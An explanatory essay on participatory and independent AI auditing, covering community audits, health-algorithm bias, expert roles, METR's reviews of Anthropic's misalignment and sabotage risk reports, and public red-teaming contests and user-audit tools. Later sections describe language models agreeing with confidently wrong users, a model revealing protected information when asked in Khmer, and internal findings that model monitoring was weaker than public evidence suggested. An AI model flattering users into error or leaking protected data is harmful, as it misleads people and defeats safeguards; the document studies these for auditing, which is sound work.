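In February 2026 the project released a free, open-source tool based on this work. The University of Sheffield's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* describes an online workbench for carrying out the audit and a methodology that guides people through the whole process. The guide is a clickable diagram that branches first by whether the system makes predictions or generates text or images, and then by how much of the system the auditors can see.

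An audit on the workbench has four stages, which the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) sets out:

1. The organisation or person starting the audit, called the instigator, describes the system in non-technical language.
2. The instigator invites users and people whom the system's decisions will affect.
3. Each participant identifies good and bad impacts, creates measures for them and sets criteria. The system gets a pass or a fail on each participant's criteria.
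4. The instigator collects the results and can draw up an action plan.

The university's description mentions only those two grades, despite what the workshop participants said about them. Letting each person set their own criteria keeps an unusual concern from being outvoted at the start, but the different verdicts must be reconciled later.

Participants decide what counts as good performance, which is more than most consultations allow, but the instigator still controls much of the process by choosing whom to invite, writing the description and deciding what to do about the results. The description's influence is easy to overlook. If the hospital wrote that its score "predicts who will need hospital care again", few patients would think to ask whether the score counts care at other hospitals.

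People also raise fewer concerns about a system that seems to work well. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) ran three workshops in which 21 people examined a search engine built for the study. Participants compared a ranking method based on keywords with one that uses a neural network to judge meaning, and they also looked at a ranking that the researchers had manipulated. They found the neural method's results more convincing, examined them less critically, and did not notice manipulations. The researchers recruited on a university campus and many participants were postgraduate students, so lack of education is an unlikely explanation.

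Those participants repeatedly asked to see more of the system, including the documents it searched and the logic of the ranking. An audit could partly meet this request by having someone other than the instigator check the system's description and add known weaknesses. SPARRA's description, for example, could mention that AI experts have already found bias in the system.

### Who set the questions in Hawai'i and at Eticas

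For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, researchers held four workshops with 22 public school educators on O'ahu. The researchers chose the general subject, generative AI in education. The educators described cultural misrepresentation they had come across and sketched tools for detecting it.

An ordinary accuracy check would have been a poor criterion because an answer can leave out important facts even when every statement in it is true. One ChatGPT output described how Hawaiians at first welcomed Captain James Cook, how tensions grew and how his visit "ended tragically" with his death in 1779. It left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

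The educators wanted tools that would identify the sources behind an answer, show whether it reflected Western narratives or Native Hawaiian experience, and flag problematic passages. For sources, they wanted more than the web links that many general-purpose tools provide. Tracing genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice, and they wanted to trace the genealogy of the knowledge in a source. An audit criterion based on this might require that an account of a historical event be traceable to the people who first told it. The researchers accept that these particular harms and designs may not apply elsewhere.

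The educators' concerns also had official backing, because the state's education department has been required to teach Hawaiian language and culture since 1987. An auditor could therefore hold a classroom chatbot to a rule the schools already have to follow, though most groups of affected people have no such rule to cite.

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, gives communities a say in which system to examine. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, sets out nine steps. The first six are planning: choosing a system, studying its context, mapping the people involved, checking whether the auditor can lawfully get enough information, building alliances and designing the method. Data collection, analysis and recommendations follow. A community can approach the auditor with a problem, or the auditor can propose a case. The auditor may suggest possible biases, but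 should develop and check these hypotheses with the people affected.

How much a community can do later in an audit depends on the auditor's access to the system. When companies refuse to provide internal data, community members can donate records of their own use or help design experiments based on their experience. If the auditor gets the source code, or collects results automatically by sending a platform repeated queries, members can only advise and observe. A community that wants to lead a code audit therefore needs to do most of its leading before the auditor starts examining the code.

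The three approaches share out the decisions differently:

| Decision | PHAWM workbench | Hawai'i workshops | Eticas's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system to examine | The instigator | Researchers chose generative AI in education | Community and auditor together |
| Which problems matter | Each participant | Educators | Community, with suggestions from the auditor |
| How to check for them | Participants, with guidance | Educators sketched tools | Auditor, in consultation with the community |
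| What to do with the results | The instigator | Outside the workshops' remit | Community, for example through a lawsuit or campaign |

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend adjusting an audit's scope to any action the community is planning. That makes the results more likely to be useful, but it also makes it easy for the company to claim that the auditor went looking for evidence against it. The best defence is probably to set the measure and threshold before collecting data, and to publish the result even if the system passes.

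### Challenging what the system is for

Most of the criteria so far measure how well, or how fairly, a system meets its objective, but sometimes the objective itself is the problem. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They found that it predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed.

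Cost is a poor measure of medical need when some people get less care for the same illness. Two patients might have the same four chronic conditions, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $8,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $5,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as less needy. The American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found little wrong.

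The researchers simulated removing this disparity by giving places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white ones. Black patients' share of those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Choosing a better target for the algorithm should achieve at least part of that increase. In a separate test, the researchers trained one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7% under the second.

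*Public Input Could Make AI Fairer, Glasgow Study Finds*, Quinn's news report on the PHAWM research, presents the 2019 case as the kind of problem that participatory audits might prevent. That is plausible, but the case doesn't show it, because researchers found the bias by comparing scores with medical records. Patients could not have done that from their own experience, and many probably did not know that an algorithm was ranking them. The SPARRA workshops provide better support. Ten people with no access to patient data put inaccurate scores for patients with low resource access at the top of their list, and they suspected that such patients leave too little data behind. They could not have proved this, but it is close to what went wrong in the American algorithm and would have helped an auditor decide what to check.

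People can challenge a system's objective without opposing the system's existence. Predicting cost is reasonable for an insurer planning next year's budget, but it became harmful when health systems used the prediction to decide who should get help. An auditor can test for this mismatch by writing down what the system predicts and what the decision is supposed to depend on, then looking for people for whom the two differ. In the readmission case, those are patients who fall ill and don't return to the same hospital.

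Other challenges can't be tested this way. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) use the example of a coin toss in *Making Algorithms Public*. An auditor can check whether the coin is biased, and can widen the audit to include how the person tosses it, but neither check addresses the objection that a coin toss is the wrong way to make the decision.

The paper applies this to Gender Shades. Two years after that study, a follow-up found no significant differences in accuracy by gender or skin colour in the same face-analysis systems, so the audit worked by its own measure. But critics of police surveillance had not wanted more accurate face recognition, because they argued that the police use it disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods, where better accuracy could make the surveillance more effective. Affected people who can choose only between measures of accuracy cannot raise that objection.

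### The case for a fixed scope

If participants can question anything, though, the auditor may struggle to compare results or finish the audit. Suppose patients at one hospital write ten criteria and the readmission score passes eight, while patients at another write ten different ones and it passes five. A regulator or buyer couldn't tell from the two totals whether the score works better at the first hospital or the second group set a harder test. If a new concern can reopen the audit at any time, the hospital may also have to renew its contract before the auditor reaches a conclusion.

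Bogen's survey orders ways of scoping an inquiry from exploratory to specific. A structured inquiry is one step narrower than open exploration and covers a defined list of harms. The list helps people agree on priorities and makes sure that basic problems get attention.

Geiger and colleagues favor keeping an audit's questions open to dispute. They contrast audits that try to settle a "matter of fact" with audits that treat a system as a "matter of concern", where people may disagree about what the question is and keep renegotiating it. They accept measuring bias but think auditors too often treat a passing result as a reason for everyone to drop their objections. A narrow scope can make an audit easy to finish because it leaves out what people were worried about. For example, the outside firm that HireVue hired found no bias, but HireVue had kept its most controversial features, including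 facial analysis, out of the audit.

Nor does a narrow question always produce a final answer. Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to be charged with another crime. Among defendants with similar records and backgrounds, the tool was almost twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants high risk. The argument then moved to which definition of fairness should apply, and a small invented example shows why more data couldn't end it:

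| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Charged again | 50 | 30 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 30 |
| Labelled high risk and charged again | 30 | 18 |
| Labelled high risk but not charged again | 20 | 12 |

The tool's high-risk label is right 60% of the time in both groups, so the tool is fair by that measure. But among people who did not reoffend, 20 of 50 in group A got the label (40%), compared with 12 of 70 in group B (17%). Both calculations are correct, so someone has to decide which error matters more. The defendants who would wait in jail because of a wrong label have an obvious claim to take part in that decision.

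The objection about comparability is still a good one, and it is a reason to divide an audit into two parts. Every hospital that buys the readmission score could run the same small set of tests, including one for equal accuracy across districts, and publish the results in the same form. Each patients' panel could then add a few criteria of its own before a closing date, and later suggestions would go to the next audit. A challenge to the objective has to be handled differently, because the auditor can't change what the score predicts. The auditor could include the challenge in the report as an open question, address it by name to the hospital managers or the software company, and set a date for their reply.

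## What developers and domain experts contribute

Patients can choose the criteria for the readmission score, but to apply them, an auditor needs developers to provide evidence and domain experts to interpret it. Some of these people have a stake in the result.

### Data, logs and old versions

How much an auditor can check depends partly on the kind of access the company grants. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, data and the company's own test results. Black-box access is enough to compare readmission scores between districts, but the auditor would need the documentation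 to learn how the company defined "readmission".

For the hospital audit, the requests might look like this:

| What the company or hospital supplies | What the auditor can do with it | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and definitions | Find out what the score counts as a readmission | Before anyone sets criteria |
| Logs of scores and visits | Check who scored above 60 and whether a nurse went | At the start, before the hospital deletes old entries |
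| Design history | Learn which other targets the engineers considered and why they rejected them | During scoping |
| A way to query the score | Change one fact about a patient and see how the score moves | During testing |
| Old versions of the score | Reproduce a past failure | As soon as somebody reports one |

Reproducing a failure takes the most cooperation. Suppose the man who stayed in bed lives alone, and the log shows he scored 52 in March. The company has since retrained the model, so running his record through the current version wouldn't show how he was scored then. An engineer has to restore the March version, feed it his record as it stood on the day he left the hospital, and check that it returns 52. Then the engineer can change one entry at a time. If correcting "lives alone" from its default of "no" to "yes" raises his score to 67, he would have had a visit, and the hospital's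 discharge form needs fixing as well as the model. If the restored version returns 58 instead of 52, the log or the archive is incomplete, and the audit should report that too. Forensic software audits use the same kind of reconstruction.

The developer may not have access to every part of the system. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca by Mökander and Floridi (2023), in which outside partners had supplied training data and models, limiting what the company and its auditors could examine. Only about a quarter of the documents in the review discussed involving such suppliers. Practitioners who commented on the robustness requirements noticed a similar gap, and the one requirement they added concerns components that someone else controls. An auditor should ask at the outset who else built parts of the system, because getting a supplier's permission can take longer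 than the tests.

### Expected behaviour, severity and ambiguous cases

In the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed, domain experts mainly help set expectations at the start and interpret results that call for judgement. An engineer can confirm that a patient's readmission score was 40, but a heart specialist has to say whether 40 was reasonable given the patient's condition.

The specialist also has to judge how serious each error was. Suppose the score misses two patients. A nurse's visit would have caught one patient's swollen ankle a day earlier and revealed that the other was taking a double dose of a blood thinner. Both count equally in an error rate. If the company can fix only one cause before the next release, it needs the specialist to identify which error put a patient in danger.

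Mahajan and colleagues (2020), quoted by Davis and colleagues, describe how they check software that reads medical scans. They wrote that a radiologist and a data scientist need to "sit together for hours" and read every case in which the AI failed. This works because each can test explanations that the other would have to take on trust. Suppose a tool misses a collapsed lung on 12 X-rays. The radiologist notices that nine of the patients were lying down, which makes a collapsed lung harder to see. The data scientist then searches the training images and finds hardly any of patients lying down. They now have a probable cause and can recommend using the tool only on patients who can stand for now. For the other three X-rays, the radiologist might decide that the original diagnosis was wrong and the tool was right.

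Reviewing a tool's errors together takes a developer and a domain expert a long time. If the tool makes mistakes on 3% of 10,000 scans, they have 300 cases to read, which would take each of them 25 hours at five minutes per case. They could read a sample instead, provided it includes the errors most likely to be dangerous.

Reading only the recorded failures also misses failures that the records count as successes. Adding a random sample of apparent successes would help with the X-ray tool, because the auditor can have the images read again. It would help less with the readmission score, because the auditor can find its unrecorded failures only by calling patients.

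Experts can also disagree with each other, as they do about the right answers for the School Attachment Monitor. A simple precaution is to have two experts rate the same cases separately before discussing them, and to report how often their ratings differed. Expert input doesn't help if the developer disregards it, as OpenAI once did when it overruled expert testers who had doubts about a model update.

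### Why experts should come in before the tests are fixed

The robustness requirements advise involving experts early, and the contents of a robustness claim help explain why. The claim must identify the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions under which it should do so, and the result that counts as a pass (the acceptance criterion). In the paper's example, an image classifier must keep a minimum accuracy when a tester adds a stated amount of visual noise. Somebody has to decide whether this kind of noise resembles what happens in real use and whether the minimum is high enough.

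Suppose 1,000 patients go home in a month and 160 of them should score above 60, the cut-off for a visit. Living alone adds 15 points, and 60 of the 160 clear the cut-off only because of those points. The software company claims that the score tolerates missing information. To test this, its engineers propose leaving the "lives alone" box at its default for 10% of patients, chosen at random. The score passes if at least 95% of the 160 still get a visit. On average, six of the 60 lose their extra points and their visit. The other 154 patients, or 96%, keep theirs, so the score passes.

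A discharge nurse would have objected to choosing the patients at random. Nurses tend to skip the box when a patient leaves in a hurry with no relative there to answer questions, and these patients often live alone. If 30 of the 100 skipped boxes belong to the 60 patients who depend on them, only 130 of the 160 get a visit. That is 81%, a clear fail, even though the number of boxes left at the default is the same.

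The heart specialist might also object to the criterion. A 95% threshold allows the hospital to lose eight visits a month. That may be tolerable if the affected patients have family nearby, but in this test none of them has anyone at home to call an ambulance.

If the nurse and the specialist raised these points only after the test, the company would already have a pass to show its customers, and a new criterion would look like an attempt to reverse the result. But experts can't foresee every problem from a written plan, so it makes sense to set the main criteria with their help before the test and keep some of their time for unexpected results.

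The evidence for the requirements is mostly professional opinion. The researchers derived 43 requirements from 74 publications, then asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement, and 41 of the 43 requirements received strong support, which suggests that people in the field find them sensible. But the researchers haven't yet tried the requirements in real audits, so nobody knows how many more problems an auditor finds by involving experts early.

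### Who leads the audit

The review by Davis and colleagues is the broadest account of how auditors combine these roles. The reviewers collected 4,259 documents from six databases and their own collection, removed duplicates and retracted papers, and voted on the rest, keeping 58. Developers, domain experts and end users each had a significant role in about 40% to 47% of those 58 documents. Policymakers had one in 17.2%, the people who operate the systems in 13.8% and managers in 10.3%.

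Developers mostly helped check how a system's parts fit together, such as whether data reached the model in the right format. Domain experts and end users more often helped check how the system worked in its setting, such as whether doctors followed its recommendations. This division is natural, but it can cause audits to miss problems. In the test of missing information, the engineers understood how a blank box affected the score and the nurses understood why it was blank, so an audit that consulted only the engineers would not have caught the problem.

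Nearly two thirds of the documents describe joint audits, with an average of three different auditor roles per document, but they usually don't state who leads or who is responsible for the conclusion. The review reports that end users took "lead auditing roles" in 39.7% of the documents, but it gives the same figure for end users having any significant role. "Lead" may therefore mean little more than reporting the faults they noticed.

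Nearly three quarters of the documents took an internal approach, probably because insiders already had the data and the model. Davis and colleagues think joint responsibility weakens these audits, since most of those who share it are neither external nor independent. They contrast this with aviation, where certification relies on trained outside auditors. They also point to a shared inspection programme for medical devices that gives regulators full access to the systems they audit. Device makers have trade secrets too, so commercial confidentiality alone can't justify keeping every outside auditor away from an AI system.

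### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Even an outside auditor who is given access relies on the developer for evidence. METR's work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an unusually well-documented example. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe is low, and METR reviews the arguments.

Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, the company supplied passages it had removed from the public version, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Auditors learn more by combining these sources, because an interview can reveal that staff don't follow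 a written procedure. But all of this evidence comes from the company, and an auditor may not know which document to ask for.

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means AI models acting on aims that their developers did not intend. Anthropic's August report, *Risk Report* (2026), divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The reviewers relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently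 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reasons for judging a model safe matter as much as the verdict. A good safeguard might still work on next year's model, but a model that is safe because it can't do much may have a more capable successor within months. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic wouldn't know why the model was judged safe.

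Anthropic's internal report included examples that the company had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Private evidence from developers can also be reassuring. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test another model, Claude Mythos 5. The model did too well for METR to set an upper limit on its abilities. The results were consistent with steady progress rather than a sudden jump, but the tests alone couldn't settle the matter. A small amount of further information from Anthropic supported the steady-progress interpretation.

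### More access, less published evidence

Shortly before the October review came out, Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic called this access "employee-like" and said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to the journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before this announcement and worked under the older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it.

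The public did not see more when METR got deeper access. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR saw extensive internal data this time and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

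Anthropic defends secrecy by arguing that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It said it made the November redactions to avoid speeding up other AI developers. Those redactions protect its business, but they also address a plausible safety concern if faster development is part of the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgement. Methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are immature, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence to find mistakes in the reasoning. Cotra's argument is weaker for a system like the readmission score, where an auditor can publish error rates by district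 without revealing the code or identifying a patient.

Others doubt that METR is independent enough for its judgement to carry this weight. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

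The last objection is the most serious. METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that friendships haven't silenced it. But an auditor who needs the company's permission for the next review has a reason to be careful in this one, and readers can't measure how careful. A more detached evaluator would also be hard to find, because Anthropic wants expertise in testing the most advanced models, and the people who have it tend to have worked near the companies that build them.

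### Safeguards for an audit that depends on insiders

Auditors have to depend on insiders, but the terms of the audit can limit insiders' influence on its conclusions. Everyone who contributes should disclose their interests, including employment, shares, past consulting and close relationships. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR's disclosure of social ties goes further. Gyges drew much of the material for his criticism from that disclosure, which counts in the disclosure's favour.

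Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, so the auditor should also separate the people who explain errors from those who judge them. A heart specialist who once advised the software company can still explain why an error happened, but a specialist with no connection to the company should decide whether it is tolerable. The company's engineers can reproduce failures and correct the auditor's facts, but the auditor alone should write the conclusions. The auditor should also at least repeat a few of the engineers' runs or choose the cases without telling them in advance.

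Developers need a chance to correct a draft because auditors make mistakes. The auditor should record each requested change, the reason for it and the decision. The software company might ask to correct "15 patients missed a visit" to "12" because three had declined one. If it also asks to change "missed" to "experienced a delay in", readers should be able to see who wanted the softer wording. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and that none altered their conclusions. For its review of the February report, METR (2026) published both the original and an updated version, explained the differences in an appendix and recommended the original to readers.

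That review also shows why an auditor needs the right to publish disagreement. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic automating research with its models was very low, but said the company's report didn't adequately support that conclusion. It objected to the small sample and framing of an internal survey, and to Anthropic counting a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. If its contract had let it publish only a final verdict, readers wouldn't have seen its objections or its reasons for agreeing.

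METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published in November alongside the larger assessment. METR again accepted that catastrophic risks were low, but disagreed about the verdict because it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A veto undermines this right even if the company never uses it. If a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the three most critical, the other seven could each truthfully state that the company redacted nothing, and readers would still get too favorable a picture. A right to redact is easier to defend if the auditor may disclose that it was used and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided information, states that, except where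 noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR went further in the November assessment, listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The hospital's contract with its auditor could include all of these terms, plus one that addresses Gyges's point about revocable access. If the software company withdraws its data or refuses to restore an old version of the score, the auditor should be free to publish that fact and list the tests it could not run as a result.

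## Users as testers, with and without AI assistance

An engineer can restore an old version of the readmission score only after somebody notices a failure, and often that person is a user who wasn't testing anything. In 2020 a researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and erased him from a video call. Twitter's software then cropped the picture so that only Madland appeared. Other users began posting pictures to see whom the algorithm would cut out, and they built on or disputed one another's results. Twitter said it had tested the cropping for bias before using it.

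Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, collected 15 cases in which users detected, investigated or tried to explain harmful system behaviour they encountered in ordinary use. They describe four phases: someone notices a problem, word spreads, users propose and test explanations, and ideally the company fixes it. How far users get depends partly on whether they can talk to each other. Small business owners who suspected Yelp of favouring its advertisers compared notes on the site's forums. Booking.com's users had few ways to communicate, so they mostly worked alone. A researcher who had noticed the same odd hotel ratings later ran a formal audit.

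Users find problems that professional testers miss because they use systems in situations the testers never imagined. One product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that writes image captions. After release, users told the team that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". This error would have been easy to test for, but the team hadn't thought of it. Another user noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. A tester would have to read Persian and think of offering condolences to one of those countries to find that error.

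Shen and colleagues started from prominent cases they already knew and searched news and social media for more. Their collection therefore leaves out most complaints that nobody took up, and probably most that were wrong, so it can't show how often users are right. Several of the "everyday users" were also experts. Joy Buolamwini, the researcher behind Gender Shades, began that project after face-analysis software failed to detect her own face, and she had the training to prove the problem. Most affected people can notice a problem but lack that training, so companies and researchers have tried to provide the missing expertise.

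### Bounties and public contests

Twitter made an early attempt in August 2021 with a "bias bounty", modelled on the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws. Its launch post, *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, explains that the company shared the cropping model and its code and asked entrants to build their own assessments. Judges scored the entries with a rubric that assigned different points to different kinds of harm. The winner showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. Other entries found that it rarely selected white-haired people in a group and that it favoured English over Arabic text in memes. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* says that entries also covered veterans, religious groups and disabled people, whom the company's earlier work had not addressed.

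The stakes were low, since Twitter had started showing ordinary photos uncropped three months earlier. Five winners shared $7,000. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but objected that the cropping algorithm was relatively unimportant and that anyone could already test it by posting pictures. Opening the algorithm that orders people's timelines would have been a more serious test.

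A much larger contest followed in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models fail at 21 challenges, on subjects from cybersecurity to human rights. They exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, which lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the models' suppliers.

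According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the testers' most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. People who mentioned their preferences or sounded confident could get a model to agree with them even when they were wrong. An honest user could do the same by accident, so audits should test normal conversations as well as deliberate attacks.

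The event was less useful for judging any particular product. The published conversations don't identify the model's supplier, and the systems weren't equivalent. Some companies provided research models with little safety training, while others added extra layers of protection. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, wrote for the White House that the event had demonstrated how effective outside red teaming can be, and that the organisers were still analysing the results.

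The 2024 contest came closer to an audit. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) calls it less flashy and more procedural than the first. *To Err is AI* (2024) explains that participants tested OLMo, an openly available language model, and won money if they showed that its documentation needed to disclose more about its purpose, abilities or hazards. They were therefore testing the model against its makers' description of it.

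Contests can also show how a tester's language affects what they find. In a 2026 challenge run by the Singapore government, testers tried to make a model reveal protected information. In English this took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, but in Khmer the first simple question worked, according to IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026). This is only one comparison, and the full analysis is still to come. But a team testing only in English could have spent an hour on that safeguard and concluded that it was fairly strong.

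### One concern, from first prompt to verified report

Unlike contests, which attract people who enjoy breaking things, WeAudit is a website for people who may never have tried to find faults in an image generator. Before building it, Deng, Wang and colleagues (*WeAudit*, 2025) watched 11 people aged 18 to 80 look for harmful output from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Ten had never used such a tool. Participants often sensed that something was wrong but couldn't say what. Most didn't think of drawing on their own lives until the researchers suggested it, and some stayed close to the examples they had seen.

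The researchers also interviewed seven practitioners who had already involved users in testing their companies' AI products. These practitioners wanted reports that stated what the user saw, why it was harmful and to whom. They also wanted a way to filter out noise without discarding a minority's concerns, which is hard when there is no list of correct answers.

WeAudit divides the work into six activities, and users can go back and forth between them. One student's report on Pakistani people shows how they fit together. The student's discovery is real, while the tags, the comment and the votes are invented to complete the example:

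1. **Explore.** The student enters "Pakistani people". A user who is short of ideas can open examples from earlier expert audits, each with an explanation of the harm and a nudge to try something closer to home.
2. **Inspect.** The images look fine at first. The student puts them next to the images for "Indian people" and sees that the quality of the Pakistani set is much worse.
3. **Reflect.** The student thinks about who would mind, and decides that the difference is "unfair for people like me who come from Pakistan".
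4. **Report.** A form asks what the student observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if somebody fixed the problem. The student tags the report "national origins", ticks a box to say that it concerns their own identity, and highlights the worst images.
5. **Discuss.** The report appears on a forum, where another user replies that "Bangladeshi people" produces poor images too.
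6. **Verify.** Ten other people read the report. Eight say that they understand why the student finds the images harmful, and two say that they can't follow the reasoning.

"Verified" here means that readers understood the report. They don't have to rerun the prompts, even though image generators give different results each time. Suppose the model produces a poor image half the time for every nationality and shows six images per prompt. Two prompts will differ by three or more poor images in about 15% of comparisons by chance. Someone who makes five separate comparisons and reports the largest gap has about a 55% chance of seeing one that large when no bias exists. An auditor should generate a new, larger batch before stating a finding. With 50 new images per prompt, chance would usually move the gap by no more than about 20 percentage points either way.

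### What 45 users found and ten practitioners wanted

Deng and colleagues tried the system with 45 students at an American university. After a ten-minute introduction, the students tested for 40 minutes and could then use the forum for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, and 17 students posted 62 comments. The researchers then paid 84 crowdworkers to verify the reports.

Seeing two sets of images together seems to have helped most. About three quarters of the reports compared prompts, and several students said they noticed a problem only when they looked back through their earlier results. The examples helped students start, which mattered because the average student took over 12 minutes to submit a first report. Students who opened more examples also submitted more reports per prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77). But many of those reports were close variations on the examples,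 so counting reports would overstate how many discoveries the examples produced. One student, for instance, looked at "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles and then reported on professional and unprofessional headshots.

The system also showed students which groups and harms others had neglected. Twelve students said this encouraged them to look elsewhere, but race and gender still made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. Nobody tagged a report with both disability and education, for example. An auditor who needs such combinations covered will probably have to assign them to someone.

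On average, about 80% of the crowdworkers who verified a report understood why the reporter considered the output harmful. Most of the poorly rated reports were unclear, partly because the form didn't ask how somebody would use the image. In a few cases, everyone on the research team understood the harm but most of the verifiers didn't. The researchers suspect that those reporters belonged to groups that were poorly represented among the verifiers. If so, a majority vote would have removed the reports that the company's staff were least likely to write.

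The ten practitioners who reviewed the results, three of them from the earlier interviews, found the reports useful. They valued the answers about why an output was harmful and to whom, and one said the identity tick-box would add credibility without requiring the company to collect detailed demographic data. Some wanted a severity rating, and they expected to need help analysing large numbers of written answers. They also liked comments expressing surprise. One said surprise predicts how people would react on social media, so developers could fix those problems first. This is a sensible way to protect a company's reputation, but it could overlook familiar stereotypes, which can be just as harmful.

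The evidence has two larger gaps. No group tested the same generator without WeAudit, so the study can't show how much WeAudit improved the reports. The practitioners were also reading about a system they didn't work on. Their praise shows that they could imagine acting on such reports, but none had to persuade a manager to pay for a fix.

### Teenagers as auditors

Young users can also know things that a company's staff don't. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, held two-hour workshops with 17 people aged 13 to 17. The teenagers tried to get results they thought were wrong or harmful from an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search suggestions. One who crocheted saw that the stitches in a generated garment weren't real stitches. Another knew enough about sharks to spot the wrong species. Two, at separate tables, tested "brain rot",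 which one described as a term that only people her age use.

Halfway through, the researchers gave a 15-minute lesson on bias, with examples such as an image search for "secretary" that showed mostly white women. The teenagers then tested the same systems again:

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts about identity | 11% | 48% |
| Share of prompts checking facts | 17% | 5% |
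| Share of identified problems that were harmful bias | 35% | 70% |
| Share of identified problems that were misinformation | 40% | 23% |

The researchers interpret the change as a deeper understanding of how AI affects society. It may be, but the teenagers were also following the examples they had seen. They then used a comparison tool like WeAudit's, with more examples about identity, and every report they submitted was about identity. The crochet and shark experts had stopped using their specialist knowledge. As with ready-made lists of harms, auditors should let people start on their own, which is how these workshops began, and keep the results from both rounds.

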